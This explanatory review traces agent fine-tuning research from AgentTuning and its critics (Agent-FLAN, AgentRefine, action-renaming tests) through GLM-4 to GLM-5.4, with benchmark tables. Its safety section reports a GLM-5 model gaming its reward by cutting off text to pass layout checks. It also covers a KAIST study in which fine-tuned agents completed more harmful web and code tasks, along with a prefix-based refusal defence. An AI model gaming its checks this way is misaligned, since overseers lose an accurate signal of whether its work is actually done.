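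Because GPT-4 had written some of the training tasks, the team also checked whether test items had leaked into the training data, though only for the held-in tasks. It searched for shared runs of ten tokens, allowing up to four mismatches, and called a test item "dirty" if such runs covered more than 80% of it. Six of the 50 ALFWorld items and one of the 200 WebShop items were dirty.

AgentTuning attributes the matches to the way ALFWorld generates its tasks, as short phrases built from a small vocabulary. For example, "cool some mug and put it in coffeemachine" counts as a match for the same sentence with "heat" in place of "cool". The paper concludes that there was no leakage. The effect on the score is small, since even if AgentLM-70B won all six of those games, its success rate without them would still be 84%.

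### Learning the format and learning to reason

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), at the University of Science and Technology of China and Shanghai AI Laboratory, published the first detailed criticism in *Agent-FLAN*. They argued that trajectories in ReAct and JSON formats teach a model both the format and the content at once, and that the model learns the format first because it is easier. In their training runs, the loss on the fixed format quickly fell to 0.04 while the loss on the content was still 0.54.

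They therefore rewrote the trajectories as ordinary conversation. The model gives its thought first and is then asked in further turns for the action and the arguments, instead of giving all three in one block with labelled fields. They kept 10% of the data in ReAct format. They also gave less weight to skills that models learned quickly, such as choosing the right tool, and more to reasoning.

Chen and colleagues were also concerned about hallucinated tool use, where a model calls a tool that doesn't exist or answers a simple question as if it were an agent task. AgentInstruct has no examples of when not to use a tool, so they added requests that need a tool when none is available and ordinary questions asked while tools are available.

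The main comparison used Llama 2 7B. To make it fair, the researchers retrained AgentTuning on the same sources as their own model: AgentInstruct plus about 23,000 examples from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use records.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | AgentLM-7B | AgentTuning, retrained | Agent-FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 22.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 28.5 |
| SciWorld | 5.9 | 13.7 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
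| WebArena | 1.2 | 0.74 | 2.71 | 4.68 |
| T-Eval (tool use) | 27.4 | 41.4 | 61.8 | 66.0 |
| Agent-H (avoiding hallucinated tool use) | 78.7 | 80.6 | 84.5 | 89.1 |
| **Average** | **27.2** | **31.7** | **38.2** | **41.7** |

The redesign improved every score, by 3.5 points on average. The retrained AgentTuning had already gained 6.5 points over the released AgentLM-7B, mostly on T-Eval, which suggests the extra tool-use data mattered more than the new format.

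Chen and colleagues write that existing methods introduce hallucinations as a side effect, but their own test doesn't show this for AgentTuning. When a plain answer was correct, the model trained with AgentTuning wrongly used ReAct format 18.1% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the original Llama 2. Agent-FLAN cut the rate to 9.9%, or to 15.6% without the added examples of restraint.

### New environments and corrected mistakes

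In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) argued that this whole family of methods transfers poorly. They retrained Llama 3 and Mistral models on Agent-FLAN's data, which includes AgentInstruct, and on data from a similar project, AgentGym, but didn't test AgentLM itself.

For their own training set, they had GPT-4o generate an environment to suit a fictional person, then play both the game master and the player. Each trajectory had to include at least two mistakes that the player corrected after seeing the result. Although the mistakes stayed in the context, the training loss excluded them, so the model learned to write the corrections but not the mistakes.

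The table gives success rates with Llama 3. "Instruct" is Meta's own chat version. Of these environments, only ALFWorld was in Agent-FLAN's training data, and none was in AgentRefine's.

| Environment | Instruct 8B | Agent-FLAN 8B | AgentRefine 8B | Instruct 70B | Agent-FLAN 70B | AgentRefine 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22.4 | 67.2 | 44.8 | 67.2 | 80.5 | 67.2 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 45.5 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 48.2 | 32.1 | 44.6 |
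| SciWorld | 7.8 | 1.1 | 14.4 | 42.2 | 5.5 | 17.7 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 10.0 | 8.3 | 16.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 38.3 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |

AgentRefine beat Agent-FLAN in all four environments that were new to both, probably in part because the main comparison left out ShareGPT's ordinary chats. AgentTuning's ablation had shown that models generalise badly without such chats, and when Fu and colleagues added them, held-out scores improved for both methods.

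The results in the Instruct columns are more damaging to the whole approach. At 70B, Meta's general-purpose Instruct model did better than both specialised models in every new environment. Fu and colleagues credit Meta's extensive alignment data and reinforcement learning. They had also adjusted their prompts on the 8B Instruct model, which may have favoured it. Still, fine-tuning on agent trajectories looked impressive in 2023 partly because Llama 2 chat was such a poor agent.

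Corrected mistakes did help in a smaller experiment with 8,000 examples, where removing them lowered success from 37.1% to 30.4% in BabyAI and from 21.7% to 11.7% in PDDL. Training on the mistakes as well as the corrections gave even lower success rates, 23.2% and 8.3%. This fits AgentTuning's result that unfiltered data hurts performance. But AgentTuning kept or discarded whole trajectories, so it lost useful recoveries in failed ones and kept wrong steps in successful ones.

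Researchers disagree about whether more data of the same kind would fix the transfer problem. Chen and colleagues found that the first quarter of their data brought most of the gain on HotpotQA, but *AgentBank* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that scaling up to more than 50,000 trajectories improved general agent ability. Imitation can also limit later training. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning reduced forgetting but hurt performance in domains missing from the fine-tuning data.

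### Renaming the actions

Fu and colleagues tested more directly what models had learned by changing the wording of familiar tasks in ALFWorld. When they changed "clean X with Y" to "clean X using Y", and did the same for heating and cooling, Agent-FLAN's success rate fell from 67.2% to 21.6%. Across four such changes, Agent-FLAN averaged 38%, while AgentRefine averaged 50%, slightly above its original score. A model trained without the corrected mistakes was just as stable, so they don't explain AgentRefine's robustness, but halving the training data made AgentRefine much less stable.

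Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, ran a similar test on the released AgentLM models. They changed only the names of the actions, first to synonyms and then to meaningless symbols such as "z1". The prompt still explained what each action did, and using an old name produced an error message. Each cell below gives the scores with original names, synonyms and symbols, in that order.

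| Model | WebShop | Database |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 / 1.3 / 2.4 | 24.0 / 31.7 / 27.0 |
| AgentLM-13B | 61.2 / 4.4 / 3.1 | 38.0 / 38.3 / 38.3 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 / 2.3 / 0.0 | 42.0 / 2.0 / 13.3 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 / 13.6 / 0.0 | 28.3 / 29.3 / 26.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 / 56.4 / 50.5 | 57.3 / 53.3 / 55.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 / 34.2 / 1.3 | 59.0 / 58.0 / 58.7 |

In WebShop, replacing "search" and "click" with "query" and "select" removed nearly all of AgentLM's ability, while GPT-3.5 did slightly better. The symbols are a less reliable test because GPT-5-mini also failed with them. On databases, only the 70B model's performance collapsed, which is a problem for AgentTuning because its evidence of transfer comes from that model.

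Gu and colleagues' set-up evidently differed from the original. With the names unchanged, the three AgentLM models won only 5%, 40% and 50% of ALFWorld games, compared with 84%, 76% and 86% in the AgentTuning paper. The drops within Gu and colleagues' own tests are still too large to dismiss, but the cause is uncertain. When the researchers allowed both sets of names, AgentLM-13B used the old ones about 15 times as often as the new ones in ALFWorld, but showed no preference in WebShop, where its score had fallen sharply.

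Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on AgentInstruct for eight passes through the data. On databases, early training raised the score with the original names but lowered it with the new ones. Further training closed much of the gap, but the recovery was weaker in the operating-system environment. The researchers suspect that models memorise names when they must learn many actions from few examples, and that simpler trajectories focused on one tool at a time would help. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) proposes adding renamed actions, misleading results and unsolvable situations to the training trajectories, and showing the right way to continue from each.

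## From GLM-4 All Tools to GLM-5.4, 2024 to 2026

AgentTuning's published models were versions of Llama 2. The group also reported using the method on its own GLM models, but its published reports don't establish whether it did so after 2024. In the report on GLM-4, Zeng and colleagues list AgentTuning among their techniques and write that they trained both GLM-4 and GLM-4 All Tools "by using the techniques above". They also cite AgentTuning and AutoWebGLM when describing ChatGLM3, the October 2023 generation and the first that could call functions and run code. They don't say whether the training data for any of these models included AgentInstruct.

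### GLM-4 All Tools

GLM-4 All Tools went online in January 2024. It is a version of GLM-4 trained further to decide when to use a web browser, a Python interpreter, a text-to-image model or user-supplied functions. The model first plans how to handle a request. If it can't complete the task alone, it calls tools in sequence, using each result in the next step. In one example, a user asks for the world's population from 2000 to 2023 and the average annual growth rate. The model looks up the figures, then calculates the rate in Python. It can browse in several rounds, whereas WebGLM searched once per question.

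Zeng and colleagues compared it with the web version of GPT-4 from the same month.

| Tool | Test | GLM-4 All Tools | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.59 | 92.72 |
| Python | MATH (competition mathematics) | 63.60 | 65.00 |
| Python | Math23K (Chinese school mathematics) | 88.50 | 88.40 |
| Browser | Information seeking | 78.08 | 67.12 |

The two systems were about equal at mathematics, and GLM-4 All Tools was well ahead at finding information. But the report doesn't describe the information-seeking questions or give their number. The two percentages match 57 and 49 right answers out of 73. If the test was that small, the lead could be due to chance.

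GLM-4 also did well on AgentBench, the group's test of agents. It scored 3.79 overall, compared with 3.77 for the best version of GPT-4 Turbo, 3.69 for the original GPT-4 and 3.62 for Claude 3 Opus. (GPT-4 scored 4.01 in 2023, but this time the researchers left out the card game because it took too long to run.) AgentInstruct's tasks came from six of the seven remaining environments. The seventh, lateral thinking puzzles, was among GLM-4's weaker results, at 15.3 compared with 16.6 for GPT-4 and 20.0 for Claude 3 Opus. If the training data did include AgentInstruct or something like it, the overall score mostly measures performance on familiar kinds of task and is little evidence of how well GLM-4 handles new ones.

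There is better evidence of progress on a problem Chen and colleagues raised in *Agent-FLAN*, that models call a tool even when none is suitable. One part of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard tests whether a model recognises that none of the available functions fits the question. ChatGLM3-6B scored 5.4% on this part and GLM-4-9B-Chat scored 87.9%. The newer model is larger and had much more training of every kind, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

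Later in 2024, the group's AutoGLM project used reinforcement learning to improve a web agent well beyond what imitation had achieved. The next generation of GLM was a general-purpose model whose training included the same sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

### GLM-4.5: trajectories throughout training

*GLM-4.5* (2025), a report by a team led by Aohan Zeng, Xin Lv, Qinkai Zheng and Zhenyu Hou, describes a model with 355 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Its training introduces agent trajectories much earlier than AgentTuning did. After learning from general text, the model goes through "mid-training" on code repositories, worked reasoning and long documents. The last part of this stage adds a large number of synthetic agent trajectories, though the team does not say how many.

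The team then trained three specialist models, for reasoning, agent work and general chat. Each began with fine-tuning on a small set of examples, which the team calls a cold start, and continued with reinforcement learning. To build fine-tuning data for agent work, the team followed four steps:

1. It collected agent software, real tools and MCP servers (programs that offer tools to a model through a common protocol), and had language models simulate further tools.
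2. Language models wrote tasks for these tools, some needing one call and some needing several.
3. Existing language models attempted the tasks. For some of them, another model played a user who revealed information over several turns.
4. Several judge models assessed whether each attempt had completed its task, and the team kept only the successes.

Finally, the team combined the specialists by fine-tuning the base model on millions of their outputs, a process called distillation. Before fine-tuning, the team removed malformed answers, checked the rest against known solutions where these existed, and checked that tool-using attempts had ended in the expected state.

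| Step | AgentTuning | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Existing training sets, plus tasks written by GPT-4 | Tasks written by language models for real and simulated tools |
| Source of trajectories | GPT-4 and some GPT-3.5 | Existing language models, later the team's own specialists |
| Filter | Reward from the environment, with a lower threshold for Mind2Web | Judge models and checks of the final state |
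| Other data in the mix | 80% chatbot conversations | Reasoning, chat and long documents, in unpublished proportions |
| Stage of training | Fine-tuning of a finished chat model | Mid-training and fine-tuning |
| After imitation | Nothing further | Reinforcement learning |

The similarities in the first four rows don't show that AgentTuning influenced GLM-4.5. The GLM-4.5 report doesn't cite AgentTuning, and by 2025 many laboratories were generating tasks with models and filtering the attempts. The documented continuity is in the people, including Aohan Zeng, AgentTuning's first author, and two other co-authors, Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang, who advised the GLM-4.5 team.

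AgentTuning's database tasks required actions in JSON, where quotation marks and line breaks inside code need backslashes. This makes long programs awkward for a model to write. GLM-4.5 instead puts each argument between tags, so most code can be written unchanged. The team found that this reduced the extra characters without making function calls less accurate.

### Reinforcement learning on search and software

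For agent work, the team chose web search and software engineering because a program can check the results. It generated some search questions by linking facts across several web pages. For other questions, people obscured details so that a simple search would not find the answer. The software tasks came from problems and fixes on GitHub, with tests that a correct solution must pass.

For each task x, the model makes K attempts, y₁ to y_K, and each earns a reward r. Training then increases

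L(θ) = E_x[ (1/K) Σᵢ (r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x)) · log π_θ(yᵢ | x) ]

where r̄(x) is the average reward of the K attempts and π_θ(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model assigns to its own words and actions in attempt i. (The report prints the formula without the last factor. In that form it always equals zero, since differences from an average cancel out.) If one of four attempts succeeds, the average is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards the successful attempt with weight 0.75 and away from each failure with weight 0.25. If all four succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

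In search tasks the reward depended only on the final answer, and in software tasks mainly on the tests. An attempt that contained a malformed tool call ended at once and earned zero. Because this training was slow, the team ran it in rounds. When progress levelled off, it replaced the original fine-tuning examples with the improved model's own outputs, fine-tuned again, and resumed reinforcement learning on harder tasks. AutoWebGLM had also learned from its own successful attempts, but the GLM-4.5 report doesn't cite it either.

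GLM-4.5 averaged 58.1 on four agent tests, second to OpenAI's o3 with 61.1. On BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web, it scored 26.4%, compared with 49.7% for o3 and 18.8% for Claude Opus 4. It fixed 64.2% of the 500 GitHub software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 70.4%. In the team's own trial on 52 programming tasks, it won 40.4% of comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4 and lost 50.0%.

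The team writes that training on search and software also improved general tool use and work in a computer terminal. This would be the kind of transfer that AgentTuning was meant to produce, but the report gives no figures for it. Unlike the AgentTuning paper, the report also does not compare versions of the model trained with and without agent trajectories, so it is impossible to tell how much the trajectories contributed.

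### GLM-5: learning from long tasks

*GLM-5* (2026), published in February, describes a model with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. The team had the same four technical leads and three more. Much of the report concerns the cost of reinforcement learning on long tasks, where some attempts take far longer than others. If training waits for a whole batch, expensive processors stand idle until the slowest attempt ends.

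GLM-4.5's training system already let some processors generate attempts while others updated the model. GLM-5 relies on this asynchronous method more heavily, with more than 1,000 attempts running at once. The generating processors receive updated weights at intervals, so the model may change partway through an attempt. Parts of that attempt then come from older versions of the model, which can make training unstable.

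To limit this, the system records the probability π_rollout that the model gave each token when it wrote it. During training, it computes the ratio

ρ_t = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_rollout(a_t | s_t)

where a_t is the token and s_t is everything before it. If ρ_t lies between 1 − ε_ℓ and 1 + ε_h, two limits that the team sets, the token counts towards the update with weight ρ_t. Outside that range, the current model differs too much from the one that wrote the token, and the system ignores it. The system also discards any attempt that began with too old a version of the model, and those that failed only because the test environment crashed.

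The team built several thousand terminal tasks and more than 10,000 software environments in nine programming languages. For search, it drew questions from a knowledge graph covering more than two million web pages, and dropped any question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight tries.

The GLM-5 team also changed fine-tuning by keeping mistakes in the trajectories but excluding them from the loss. Fu and colleagues had done the same in *AgentRefine*, though GLM-5's report doesn't cite them.

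The table shows the team's main results for agent and software work. GLM-4.7 is the version before GLM-5.

| Test | GLM-5 | GLM-4.7 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 | 73.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 56.2 | 41.0 | 59.3 | 54.0 |
| BrowseComp | 62.0 | 52.0 | 37.0 | – |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 67.8 | 52.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Tool-Decathlon (long tool-use tasks) | 39.2 | 23.8 | 43.5 | 46.3 |
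| Vending-Bench 2 (final balance of a simulated business) | $4,432 | $2,377 | $4,967 | $3,591 |

GLM-5's BrowseComp score depends partly on the software around the model. The model scored 55.3% with its full history in the context and 62.0% when the software deleted all but the five most recent tool results. Adding a rule that deleted the tool history whenever it grew too long raised the score to 75.9%.

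Results on new problems were less impressive. SWE-rebench continually collects recent problems from GitHub, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. In January 2026, GLM-5 solved 42.1% of them and GLM-4.7 solved 41.3%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 43.8% and GPT-5.2 solved 51.7%. The GLM-5 team concludes that its model generalises well to new software problems. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 supports this, but GLM-5's four-point lead over GLM-4.7 on SWE-bench Verified almost disappeared on SWE-rebench.

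GLM-5 also had trouble with long sequences of program changes that build on one another. It completed 52.3% of the steps in the team's own evaluation, compared with 61.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. The team explains that a poor edit at one step can cause tests to fail at later steps.

### GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.4

Later versions improved quickly on independent rankings. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on its Intelligence Index in June 2026, 11 points more than GLM-5.1 and the highest of any model with downloadable weights (*GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026). The two models are the same size, but GLM-5.2 generated 43,000 tokens per task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1, so some of the gain may come from longer work on each problem. GLM-5.3 followed in August and scored 60 on a slightly revised index (Artificial Analysis, *GLM-5.3 (max)*).

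In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index that takes 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers. GLM-5.3 scored 32 on it and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews. GLM-5.3's new score isn't comparable with its earlier 60, because the tests are different. But the gap between the best closed model and the best open one also widened, from 3 points to 12. It may have widened because open models owed part of their earlier scores to familiarity with public tests, or because the new index puts more weight on practical agent work.

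GLM-5.4 went on sale on 23 November 2026 through Zhipu's Coding Plan subscription. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that the model can now interpret images. It is also the first GLM model to run one group of layers several times for each token, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. Zhipu says the model is about as capable as models with two to three trillion parameters, according to 罗 (2026) in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*. Zhipu published no technical report at launch, so the content of the model's agent training is unknown.

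In an early outside trial, *实测GLM-5.4*, 雷峰网 preferred GLM-5.4's work to GPT-6.2 Astra's for a city scene at night, the layout of a game's controls and video effects. These judgments of taste on a handful of creative tasks are little evidence of how the model performs in long agent work. Willison (2026) noted in *GLM-5.4* that Zhipu plans to release the weights only after "necessary safety hardening".

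### Safety tests and refusals

The published safety tests of GLM models mostly measure what a model knows. Zeng and colleagues tested GLM-4 on the Chinese part of SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as illegal activities, privacy and physical health. GLM-4 scored 87.2, compared with 87.5 for Claude 3 Opus and 89.7 for GPT-4. The team also removed risky training examples and had testers try to provoke unsafe answers. But a model that picks the safe answers on a multiple-choice test can still carry out a harmful request when it has a browser or a terminal.

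The only safety evaluation in the GLM-4.5 report is again SafetyBench, on which the model scored 89.9, although annotators also considered safety when they compared answers for reinforcement learning. GLM-5's report has no safety evaluation, but it describes one case of a model gaming its reward. While learning to make slides, the model cut off overlong text to satisfy the layout checks, and the team changed the checking software to prevent this.

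In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, a study from the South Korean university KAIST, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on harmless agent tasks and then asked them to do harmful ones. One of the three open models was GLM-4-9B-Chat. The web training data came from the Tsinghua group's WebRL project, and the programming data came from CodeActInstruct. The harmful web tasks included illegal file sharing, and the harmful programming tasks came from RedCode-Exec, a test of whether agents will run dangerous code. Each cell gives the percentage before and after fine-tuning.

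| Model | Harmless web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmful code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
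| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | – | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | – | – | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but not always because it refused fewer. On the web, refusals fell only for Llama. GLM-4-9B refused two of the 63 harmful web tasks before fine-tuning and three afterwards, but the number it completed doubled from 17 to 34 because it had become more capable. On programming tasks, refusals fell for all five models. The effect is clearest for Llama, which completed many more of the harmful programming tasks while its success on harmless ones stayed at 71.8%. Llama's exact web figures are less certain, because another table in the paper puts its harmful completions after fine-tuning at 76.2%.

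Hahm and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't change the model's weights. They noticed that refusals nearly always begin with words such as "I can't". When they forced the fine-tuned Llama model to start every reply that way, it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Their method, Prefix Injection Guard, searches for a better opening. A language model proposes five openings per round for 20 rounds, building on the best ones so far, and the researchers choose the one with the highest combined score for completing harmless tasks and refusing harmful ones.

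This raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on programming tasks, and by 87 points for GLM-4-9B on web tasks. Success on harmless tasks fell by less than two points on average. The protection is incomplete. With it, Llama refused only 35.6% of harmful programming tasks, or 39.1% when the researchers added a separate filter model. It also depends on whoever runs the model, since anyone who downloads open weights can leave the opening out.
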